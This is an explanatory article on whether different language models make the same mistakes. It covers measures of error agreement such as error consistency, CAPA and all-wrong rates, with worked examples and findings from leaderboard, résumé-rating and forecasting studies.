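# Do different language models make the same mistakes? Measurements of error agreement across architectures, developers and accuracy levels

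## What does it mean for two language models to make the same mistake?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who compare them usually count how many test questions each one gets right. A smaller group of researchers studies whether models from different companies get the same questions wrong and give the same wrong answers.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on 305 four-option questions. One question was about which authority has jurisdiction over a consumer-protection matter, and the correct option was "both". All fifteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got it wrong.

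Suppose a lawyer had asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini this question. If one had picked "both" and the other a single authority, only one model would have been wrong, and the disagreement would have given the lawyer a reason to check. If they had picked different single authorities, both would have been wrong, but the lawyer would still have seen a disagreement. If they had picked the same single authority, the lawyer would have seen two rival companies' models agree and had no reason to check. Fifteen models chose among only three wrong options, so at least five must have chosen the same one.

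A "joint error" is a question that both models in a pair get wrong, whether or not their answers match. The pair's "agreement when both wrong" is the share of joint errors on which the two models give the same wrong answer. "Error agreement" is a loose term for either kind of overlap.

A matching wrong answer means more when there were more wrong answers to choose from. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) gives a case from European law. The published text of a regulation on plastics in contact with food made a certain test optional, and an official correction later made it mandatory. Five models all answered that the test was not mandatory. The old text may well explain their agreement, but the question allows only two answers, so any two models that get it wrong will match.

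### Models, benchmarks and answer keys

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network predicts text well, typically by estimating which word comes next. To get an answer to a multiple-choice question, testers either take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability or prompt the model to output one of the options.

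A benchmark is a fixed set of questions given to many models, with an answer key listing the answers its makers recorded as correct. Accuracy is the share of questions on which a model's answer matches the key. On the Colombian questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, while random guessing would give about 25%. Accuracy shows how many questions a model got wrong but not which ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 50% accuracy may fail on completely different questions.

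In all this work, a "mistake" is an answer that does not match the answer key, but keys and questions also contain errors. Legal specialists reviewed the Colombian benchmark in several stages, yet one question still had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and others referred to a government resolution that the models were not given. When nearly every model fails a question like that, the question itself is the common cause, so the failure is poor evidence that the models resemble each other.

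The same doubt applies to a medical test in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), where twelve models from six companies all missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal singled out the cases where at least eight of the twelve chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. In those cases the models may share a misconception, but the key may also be wrong.

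### What can differ between separately built models

Language models differ most visibly in their developer, the company or group that built them. They also differ in network design, size and training data. Size usually means the number of parameters, which ranged from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion in the medical study.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers teach it to answer questions and follow instructions, using a smaller set of more carefully prepared data, such as expert-annotated solutions or people's preferences between two answers.

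Two models can differ in some of these respects and share the rest. NVIDIA made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, for instance, by further training Meta's Llama 3.1, so the two models have different developers and different post-training but share Meta's pretraining and network design. Someone who used each model to check the other would get less variety than they might expect from two companies' models.

That link is public, but others may not be. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. Google's Text-Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A match that close suggests a common origin much more than coincidence,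 but the answers alone cannot prove it. For many commercial models, then, "independently built" means only that outsiders know of no link.

### Two senses of "architecture"

Architecture is the design of the network, and researchers use the word at two very different levels.

Studies of public leaderboards usually identify a model's architecture by a family label. Kim and colleagues took their labels from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. The label names the software design that a model's files follow, such as Llama, Qwen2, Mistral or Gemma2. These designs differ in detail, but nearly all are transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Of the 349 models on the list, only Falcon3-Mamba, which has 7 billion parameters, has a label from outside the transformer family.

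Such labels are also a rough guide to ancestry. The Llama label covers many descendants of Meta's own models, but also Yi from 01.AI, most of the Falcon3 series from Abu Dhabi and a 67-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Closely related models can also have different labels. A 20-billion-parameter chat model from the InternLM project is listed under InternLM's own label, while a relative that another user "llamafied", meaning converted to Llama's format, is listed as a Llama. If two models with the same label make the same mistakes, the reason may be a shared architecture or shared parameters.

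In the stronger sense, architecture separates kinds of network that process text in different ways:

- A transformer works by attention. At each word it computes how relevant every earlier word is and draws on those words directly.
- A state-space model, such as Mamba, compresses what it has read into a running memory of fixed size and updates that memory with each new word. It has no direct access to the earlier words.
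- A hybrid combines attention layers and state-space layers in one network. AI21's Jamba models are an example.
- A diffusion language model starts from a passage of blanks or noise and fills it in over several rounds, often at many positions at once, where the other kinds write from left to right. The network that does the filling in is often itself a transformer, so the contrast lies in how the model learns and writes more than in its parts.

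A finding about family labels is therefore very weak evidence about whether a state-space model would make different mistakes from a transformer. Kim and colleagues had three Jamba models among the 71 in their other leaderboard dataset, but they lacked consistent design information for that dataset and compared architectures using only the Hugging Face list.

### Why a second opinion can fail

Someone who asks a second model to check the first is relying on the two to fail on different questions. Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, so that each misses 100. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that one model's failure on a question does not change the other's chance of failing on it, the second model misses about a tenth of the 100 questions the first one missed. That makes about 10 joint errors, or 1% of the test. If the two models instead fail on exactly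 the same questions, there are 100 joint errors, or 10% of the test, even though each model's accuracy is still 90%.

The effect on trust is even larger. If each question has four options and the independent models pick at random among the wrong ones when they err, they will agree on about 813 questions, and only about 3 of the agreed answers will be wrong. A user could reasonably treat their agreement as near-proof that an answer is right. Two models with identical mistakes agree on all 1,000 questions, including the 100 they get wrong, so the second model adds nothing. Models that fail on the same questions but always give different wrong answers would be much more useful, because they would disagree on all 100.

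We should not expect real models to make errors fully independently, since some questions are harder than others for almost any model. How far their errors depart from independence matters wherever people rely on several models at once, as when one model grades another's work, several vote on an answer, or different employers screen the same applicants with different products.

### How the question arose

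Measurements of error agreement began in image recognition. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) asked whether image-recognition networks see as people do. They reasoned that two systems with the same strategy should make mistakes on the same images. They introduced error consistency, which measures how much more often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same item than their accuracies alone would predict. Zero means no more overlap than chance, and one means complete overlap.

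The main tests used data from ten people and sixteen standard networks that had sorted the same images into sixteen categories, such as car, dog and chair. The images were deliberately difficult and included line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. In all three tests, the networks were more consistent with each other than the people were with each other. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three. The highest value, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

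Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks made similar mistakes "irrespective of architecture", and warned that combining such networks might help less than hoped. But all sixteen were trained on the same image collection, so the experiment could not show whether networks trained on different data would also make similar mistakes.

A separate line of work started from the decisions that people hand over to algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region that grows only one crop. They showed that monoculture can cause harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms hire from one pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator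 or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

Under fairly mild assumptions about ranking errors, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by adopting it, but the two firms together make worse hires than if both had kept their own evaluators. This happens because a firm that hires second and shares the algorithm gets the runner-up from the ranking its rival used, with the same errors, whereas its own evaluator would give it a fresh assessment. A perfect algorithm would not cause this harm, because the firms would hire the two best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

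Few organisations share an entire algorithm, but many use systems with parts in common. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) therefore extended the idea of monoculture from identical systems to similar ones. Its component-sharing hypothesis is that if decision-makers' systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model, more people will get a bad outcome from all of them. For example, every employer might reject the same applicant even though no two employers use the same software. The paper's tests partly supported the hypothesis.

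Two papers at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning measured error agreement between language models on a large scale. This had become practical because public leaderboards were releasing each model's answer to every question, not just its score. Kim and colleagues compared all 60,726 pairs among their 349 Hugging Face models. In their other leaderboard dataset, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Goel and colleagues examined 130 models with a new similarity score and found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. Both papers treated two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which error consistency does not do.

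The models in these two papers date mostly from 2024 or earlier, but work from 2026 has examined newer models and other tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, builds on the two papers' finding that models from different companies make correlated errors. It reports a similar correlation between the errors of language models and those of a different kind of automated judge. Its data could not show whether the correlation came from shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

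## How is error agreement measured?

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 100 four-option questions and each gets 80 right. These invented counts show how their results overlap:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A right** | 72 | 8 |
| **A wrong** | 8 | 12 |

A and B choose the same wrong option on 8 of the 12 joint errors and different wrong options on the other 4. Depending on the measure, a researcher could correctly report the similarity of this pair as 0.80, 0.67, 0.50 or 0.42.

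Measures of error agreement differ in what they count as agreement and in their null model, which describes how often two language models would agree if they were independent. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that claims of excess agreement are meaningless without a null model, and that the usual null models don't account for how hard each question is.

### Raw agreement

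Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. A and B agree on the 72 questions that both get right and on 8 that both get wrong, so their raw agreement is 0.80. The calculation needs no answer key, but the result mostly reflects accuracy, because two models that are both right must agree.

If A and B made their mistakes independently and picked wrong options at random, they would still agree on about 65 questions. Both would be right on 64 (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), and they would choose the same wrong option on one or two. Two independent models with 95% accuracy would agree on about 90, so their raw agreement would be higher than A and B's even though they would share almost no mistakes.

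### Agreement when both wrong

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. A and B gave the same wrong answer on 8 of those 12 questions, so their agreement when both are wrong is 8/12, or 0.67.

If a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option, two models that both err on a question with k options have a 1/(k − 1) chance of picking the same one, because k − 1 of the options are wrong. This chance level is 1 with two options, 0.33 with four and 0.11 with ten. An agreement rate of 0.67 is therefore twice the chance level on a four-option test and six times the chance level on a ten-option test. Kim and colleagues averaged 1/(k − 1) over all the questions in their Hugging Face data, which have between three and ten options, and got a chance level of 0.127.

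Models favor some wrong options over others, so their errors can match even when they share no misconception. If two models each choose the first option in 70% of their errors and spread the rest evenly over the other three, this bias alone will make them match on about 52% of the questions they both miss. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for such bias by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions that both models missed and counting how many still match. The test requires the original answers to match more often than the shuffled ones.

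Small samples are another difficulty. A and B answered 100 questions, but this measure uses only 12 of them. If the models picked at random, they would match on 8 or more of the 12 about 2% of the time, and on 7 or more nearly 7% of the time, so one match fewer would have left real doubt about whether the agreement was due to chance. More accurate models make fewer joint errors, which makes the sample smaller still. One comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a Claude model, used only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant.

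The measure's most serious flaw is that it does not depend on how often joint errors happen. Suppose another pair of models, also 80% accurate, has only 2 joint errors, and the two models give the same wrong answer each time. Their agreement when both wrong is 1.00, although they fail together less often than independent models, which would have about 4 joint errors. Someone who wants a second opinion should much prefer this pair to A and B, but the measure ranks it as more alike.

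In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead divide the number of matching wrong answers by the number of cases in which at least one model is wrong. A and B then score 8/28, or 0.29, and the pair with two joint errors scores 2/38, or 0.05, which is the more useful order.

The chance level for this score depends on how often both models would be wrong and how often their wrong answers would match. Two independent models with 80% accuracy would both be wrong in 0.04/0.36, or 11%, of the cases where at least one is wrong. If they picked wrong options at random, they would match in a third of those cases, which gives a chance level of about 0.04. Tieman and Markou replace the one third with an estimate based on how often the other models in their study choose the same wrong answer to each question.

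Tieman and Markou also had every model answer each question five times, which gives 25 comparisons per question for each pair of models. A model whose answers vary between two options counts as partly agreeing with each. Because everything is combined into one score, a pair with many joint errors and few matches can get the same score as a pair with few joint errors that all match. Tieman and Markou acknowledge this and suggest that future work separate how often both models err from how often their errors match.

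### Error consistency and correlation

Error consistency, the measure from Geirhos and colleagues, uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Its starting point, c_obs, is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong. For A and B that is (72 + 12)/100, or 0.84. If the models have accuracies a1 and a2 and err independently, the expected share is

c_exp = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2)

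which here is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Error consistency is then

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

Dividing by 1 − c_exp gives complete overlap a score of 1. Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for measuring agreement between two human raters, uses the same rescaling. The agreement between A and B is halfway between chance and complete overlap.

The range of possible scores depends on the two models' accuracies. Two models with 80% accuracy that never miss the same question score −0.25, the lowest score possible for such a pair. A model with 80% accuracy and one with 60% cannot score above about 0.55, even if the weaker model misses every question the stronger one misses, because out of every 100 questions it must also miss 20 that the stronger one gets right. So a low score may partly reflect a gap in accuracy, and it is risky to compare pairs with very different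 gaps.

The score also varies by chance. Geirhos and colleagues measured this variation by simulating many pairs of independent observers, because a widely used formula for kappa's margin of error is wrong. If two independent models answer 100 questions with 80% accuracy, their score will fall between roughly −0.2 and 0.2 about 95% of the time. The score of 0.50 for A and B is well outside that range.

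Some researchers report a correlation of errors instead. They write 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, and compute the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists. If e1 and e2 are the models' error rates, this comes to

(share of joint errors − e1 × e2) / √(e1 × (1 − e1) × e2 × (1 − e2))

For A and B, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, again 0.50. The two measures are always equal when the models are equally accurate and can differ otherwise. For the 80% and 60% pair above, the highest possible correlation is 0.61. Geirhos and colleagues left out correlation because they considered it an unsuitable measure of agreement.

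A third version, the tetrachoric correlation, assumes that each right or wrong answer reflects a hidden score, as a pass or fail reflects an exam mark. It estimates how strongly the two models' hidden scores are correlated. For the table for A and B, it is about 0.75. Two papers could therefore report "error correlations" of 0.50 and 0.75 from identical data if they used different versions.

None of these three figures depends on which wrong answers the models gave. Error consistency for A and B is 0.50 whether they match on all 12 joint errors or on none. Goel and colleagues give the extreme case: two models that are always wrong have perfect error consistency even if their answers never match. The formula actually gives 0/0 for that pair, but if both models get only the same one question right out of 100, the score is exactly 1 even if their answers to the other 99 all differ.

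*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) compares measuring error agreement to marking an exam. If two students miss the same question, it may simply have been hard. If they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be ambiguous. Xu and colleagues therefore apply Cohen's kappa only to the items both systems get wrong, and estimate chance agreement from how often each system chooses each label.

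This method suits image recognition, where "dog" means the same thing for every picture, better than multiple choice, where the answers to each question can be listed in any order. If both models spread their wrong answers evenly over four letters, the method gives a chance level of 1/4. The real chance level is 1/3, because each question has only three wrong answers.

### CAPA

Goel and colleagues designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to count different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities that a model assigns to all the options. CAPA keeps the formula (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp) but redefines both c_obs and c_exp.

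For the observed term, they take one question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Averaging over all questions gives c_obs. The chance term is

c_exp = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × average of 1/(k − 1)

where p1 and p2 are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option. The first part is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to match, if wrong options are equally likely.

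When probabilities are unavailable, Goel and colleagues assign a probability of 1 to the option that the model chose and 0 to the others. For A and B, c_obs equals the raw agreement, 0.80, and c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. CAPA is therefore 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. This is lower than the error consistency of 0.50 mainly because the four joint errors with different answers now count as disagreements. If each question had only two options, CAPA calculated this way would equal error consistency.

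The full form of CAPA can give very different results from a comparison of single answers. Suppose that on a two-option question one model assigns the options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another assigns 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers differ, although their probabilities are almost identical. In a second pair, one model assigns 0.99 and 0.01, and the other 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers match, although one model is nearly certain and the other is close to guessing. CAPA's observed term is about 0.50 for the first pair and 0.51 for the second, so it hardly separates the two pairs, whereas comparing top answers would show complete disagreement in the first and complete agreement in the second.

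CAPA can be well below 1 even when a model is compared with itself, if the model is unsure of its answers. In a worked example from Goel and colleagues, a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the options of one question, which it gets right, and 0.8 and 0.2 to those of another, which it gets wrong. Its CAPA with itself is only 0.49. Goel and colleagues also found that, on their benchmarks, models trained to follow instructions gave overconfident probabilities, while models without that training were well calibrated. Some of the difference in CAPA between such groups could therefore come from confidence alone.

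The next table shows how the measures change when the wrong answers change. A and B have 12 joint errors in each of the first three rows, which differ only in how many of those errors match. The last row is the pair with two joint errors. All the models are 80% accurate, and CAPA is computed from single answers.

| Joint errors | Same wrong answer | Raw agreement | Agreement when both wrong | Error consistency | CAPA | Matches ÷ cases with at least one wrong |
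|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.00 | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.05 |

In the first row, CAPA is above zero although the models never give the same wrong answer. This is because A and B are both right on 72 questions, while independent models would both be right on 64. Tieman and Markou object to CAPA because it counts this agreement on right answers, while people who use several models for safety care about what happens when models fail.

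When two models' accuracies are fixed, each additional question that both get right means one more that both get wrong. A and B have 8 more shared successes than independent models would, so they also have 8 more joint errors (12 instead of 4). This weakens the objection, because the surplus does reflect shared failure. But CAPA combines that surplus with the matching of wrong answers, and a reader can't separate the two from the final score alone. Explaining why two models look alike requires at least the number of joint errors and the number of those in which both models gave the same wrong answer.

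### The all-wrong rate of a pool

For pools of more than two models, error agreement can also be measured by the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in the pool answers wrongly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studies this rate, which limits the accuracy of any system that must pick one of the models' answers.

Pairwise figures do not determine the all-wrong rate. Chen proves this with three models and four questions. The table lists which of the models A, B and C get each question wrong in two pools.

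| Question | Wrong in pool 1 | Wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, every model misses two of the four questions, so each has 50% accuracy, and every pair has exactly one joint error. Every pair's error correlation and error consistency are therefore zero, as they would be for independent models. If each question has only two options, wrong answers always match, and the single-answer versions of all the other pairwise measures are also the same in both pools. But the all-wrong rate is zero in pool 1 and 25% in pool 2. Three fully independent models with 50% accuracy would have a rate of 12.5%, so inferring independence from the pairwise figures would be a mistake in both cases.

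Goel and colleagues extend CAPA to larger groups by averaging the observed and chance terms over all pairs, so the extended score is also the same for both pools.

Chen's measurements suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In a test of 67 models on 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, all the models failed on the same 17 problems, an all-wrong rate of 5.2%. Chen then predicted this rate from the average pairwise correlation, using a standard statistical model in which a single common factor links all the errors. The prediction was 0.16% with the Pearson correlation of 0.53, and 2.1% with the tetrachoric correlation of 0.78, which is the right input for that statistical model. Using all the pairwise correlations separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

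With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% is above the predictions. The predictions also fell further short as the number of models grew. They matched the measured rate for pairs, as they must, but the measured rate for the full pool was about 2.5 times the prediction from the tetrachoric correlation.

The all-wrong rate also has weaknesses. Adding a model to a pool can lower the rate but never raise it, so rates from pools of different sizes are not comparable. On multiple-choice tests, even a model that guesses can lower the rate. Sixty-seven independent random guessers would almost never all miss the same four-option question. The rate also does not show whether the models gave the same wrong answer or different ones.

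### Ratings and forecasts

When a model rates a job applicant from 1 to 10 or puts a probability on an event, researchers use residuals, which are the model's number minus a reference number. If a person's reference rating is 5 and two models give 8 and 7, the residuals are 3 and 2. Researchers use residuals because these tasks have no wrong options to match, and counting joint errors would tell us little when almost every rating is at least slightly off.

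Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings. They rated 450 of the pairings by hand and correlated the residuals for each pair of models. A high correlation means that both models tend to overrate the same applicants and underrate the same applicants.

Without reference answers, a correlation shows only that models agree. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that seven models gave to the same texts for properties such as sentiment and integrity. The average correlation between models was 0.52, but it ranged from 0.23 for a measure called the specificity ratio to 0.85 for sentiment. The high correlation for sentiment is not evidence of shared mistakes, because two models that both scored sentiment correctly would also produce it.

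The correlation between two models' residuals misses any error that is the same for every item, because a correlation depends only on how numbers vary around their average. If both models rate every applicant exactly two points too high, their residuals never vary, and the correlation cannot capture the shared error, so researchers also need to report the average residuals.

Errors in the reference can also look like errors that the models share. Suppose that two models' ratings each equal the true value plus an independent error, and that the human rating also contains an error. Subtracting the human rating from each model's rating puts the same human error, with its sign reversed, into both residuals. If the human errors vary as much as each model's errors, the residuals will have a correlation of 0.5 even though the models share no mistakes. Kim and colleagues warn that résumé ratings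 are subjective, so this effect could well inflate the correlations in their data.

Forecasts have a similar problem. The natural reference is the outcome, scored as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Two models might both forecast 70% for every event in a series where each event's true probability is 70%.

If two models both correctly give each event a 70% chance, their residuals (forecast minus outcome) are both −0.3 when an event occurs and 0.7 when it does not. The residuals correlate perfectly, although neither model has made a mistake. Forecast residuals reflect both chance and error, and researchers need many forecasts and a sensible null model to separate the two.

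The same subtraction works for right and wrong answers. Jo and colleagues use item response theory, a statistical model of ability and question difficulty, to estimate each model's chance of success, and then subtract that estimate.

### Why free text is harder

Unlike multiple choice, free text has no short list of possible answers and no easy way to tell whether two answers are the same. Goel and colleagues suggest a version of CAPA for short written answers that counts only exact matches. They treat a chance match between wrong answers as practically impossible because the range of possible answers is unlimited, which leaves c_exp = a1 × a2. With the counts for A and B, CAPA would be 0.16/0.36, or 0.44.

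That shortcut can understate or overstate how similar two models are. "12 mg" and "twelve milligrams" would count as different answers, which hides real agreement. If a problem asks for a small whole number, two models can easily match by luck, and the formula would count that as similarity.

For longer answers, a person or program has to judge whether two answers count as the same. Chen gave 18 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the answer options removed. Five language models then judged whether each response was equivalent to the reference answer, and none graded its own responses. The judges mostly agreed, with pairwise kappas between 0.73 and 0.92.

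The all-wrong rate depended heavily on how Chen combined the judges' verdicts. On the 79 questions with complete data, it was 12.7% by majority vote, 24.1% if a response needed every judge's approval, and 3.8% if one judge's approval was enough. The rate was about zero when the same questions were asked in multiple-choice form.

The panel judged only whether each response was correct. To find out whether two wrong responses contained the same mistake, the judges would have had to compare responses in pairs, up to 153 pairs per question for 18 models. Judges that are language models may also share the misconceptions they are supposed to detect.

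Grading faults can make models appear to share errors they didn't make. An early version of Chen's automatic grader for other tests took the first letter it found as the model's answer, which put the accuracy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick off by 26 percentage points. In the free-text test, some models used their whole length limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. If Chen had marked those blanks as wrong, hard questions that need long reasoning would have looked like shared failures. Chen asked again with limits four and then eight times as long, but still had complete data for only 79 of the 130 questions.

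## How often do models give the same wrong answer?

On multiple-choice tests, two models that both miss a question pick the same wrong option far more often than they would by choosing at random. The largest measurement, by Kim and colleagues, mostly covers models from 2024 or earlier. Later studies also find shared failures in newer models and in other tasks, such as forecasting, programming and the work of AI agents, but some of the published figures overstate or understate the overlap.

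### Leaderboard questions

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard has 12,032 questions in 14 subject areas, such as business, history and computer science, and more than 80% of the questions have ten options. From its 500 most accurate models, all with downloadable parameters, they kept every model from a major developer that had usable data and at most five from any individual who adapts other people's models. This left 349 models.

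The other leaderboard is Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, or HELM. It covers 71 models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and has 14,042 questions, each with four options. In *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, Stanford AIMS Lab's public copy of the data, the most accurate model is the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 87.6%.

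| Leaderboard | Mean agreement when both wrong | Chance level | Difference | Ratio | Difference ÷ (1 − chance level) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HELM | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.8 | 0.40 |
| Hugging Face | 0.423 | 0.127 | 0.296 | 3.3 | 0.34 |

HELM has the higher agreement rate, but its chance level is also higher because its questions have only three wrong options. The chance levels differ by 0.21 and the agreement rates by only 0.18, so the Hugging Face models exceed chance by more, both in percentage points and as a multiple. Among the measures that account for chance, HELM is higher only on the rescaled figure in the last column, which divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess.

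The 0.60 is therefore not evidence that HELM's models are more alike. Kim and colleagues also calculated agreement on questions that at least one model in a pair missed. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the fitted agreement was 0.24 on both leaderboards.

The Hugging Face models matched about 42% of the time, as often as if they had been picking at random among 2.4 wrong options, although most of the questions had nine. The HELM models matched as often as if they had been picking at random among 1.7 wrong options, although the questions had three.

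All 60,726 Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the 2,485 HELM pairs gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Agreement was highest between near-copies. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and text-only Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, and the Google and Writer models described earlier did so on almost all of theirs.

Known relatives do little to raise the average, though. For an average Hugging Face pair with different companies and different base designs, the fitted rate was still 0.398. (The same regression links higher accuracy to more agreement.)

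One HELM question asks how a court would probably rule on a state law that makes new political candidates collect five times as many signatures as earlier ones. All 71 models got it wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab shows six of their answers, from models by Anthropic, AI21, Writer and the Qwen team. The answer key lists D, but five of the six chose B and one chose A.

### Newer models on multiple choice

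Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks that range from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. Their chance-corrected score averaged about 0.14, where 0 means no more matching errors than chance and 1 is the maximum. The score also counts cases in which only one model errs, and its baseline already allows for wrong options that many models choose, so the result does not mean that newer models agree less than the HELM models.

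Pairs of models differed widely. Tieman and Markou illustrate the spread with four pairs whose scores, before correction for chance, ranged from 0.02 to 0.47.

In a much smaller comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku chose the same wrong option on 10 (67%) of the 15 questions they both got wrong. Shuffling their wrong answers gave an expected match rate of 31%, so a preference for certain answer positions is unlikely to explain the agreement.

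It is hard to tell whether agreement between models has grown since 2024. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the passages that models and human readers pick out of texts. Agreement beyond chance was 0.056 between two 2024 models and 0.178 between two 2026 models. But the 2026 group had more large commercial models, and agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor. Picking the same passage is also not an error, so these results are only indirect evidence about shared mistakes.

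### Résumé ratings

Kim and colleagues ran their résumé test on 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. For pairs of models from different companies, the average correlation between residuals was about 0.65.

This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the earlier example showed, noise in the human ratings could produce a correlation of 0.5 even if the models shared no mistakes. The raw ratings give more reason for caution. They correlated at about 0.64 for an average pair of models from different companies. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.73 for Amazon's Nova Pro, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.46 for Mistral's small 7B model. So two models agreed with each other about as well as a good model agreed with the human ratings. If the models shared many mistakes that people did not make, they should agree with each other noticeably more.

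### Forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers were all known by the end of 2025. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the models work as "a single oracle with noise".

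The correlations do not support that conclusion, because Spiro subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. That alone can produce a perfect correlation, as with the identical 70% forecasts described earlier, even when the forecasts differ. If one forecaster always says 0.5 and another always says 0.6, without either reading the questions, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1.

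Varied forecasts have the same problem. If two sets of forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, the correlation between their errors is

outcome variance / (outcome variance + forecast variance)

If half of the events happen, the outcome variance is 1/4. If both forecasters pick numbers at random between 0 and 1, the forecast variance is 1/12. The correlation between their errors is then 0.75, about the same as for two of Spiro's three pairs.

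Random guessing is too crude a baseline for skilled models, because forecasts that track the outcome cancel part of it in the error. But these models had little skill. Spiro measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.18.

Spiro also repeated the analysis without 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, because the models had probably seen those outcomes in training. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. But the Brier scores on the remaining 414 questions were between 0.21 and 0.25, and two of the models barely did better than always forecasting 50%, so their errors could easily depend mostly on the outcome, which is the same for every model.

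Spiro gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, but does not explain the calculation. If the figure came from yes-or-no questions and the same subtraction, the shared outcome would inflate it too, and 0.1 to 0.3 would be surprisingly low. If it came from another kind of estimate or another method, it is not directly comparable with the models' correlation, which Spiro says is three to five times higher. A fair test would measure the correlation between individual people's errors on the same 568 questions.

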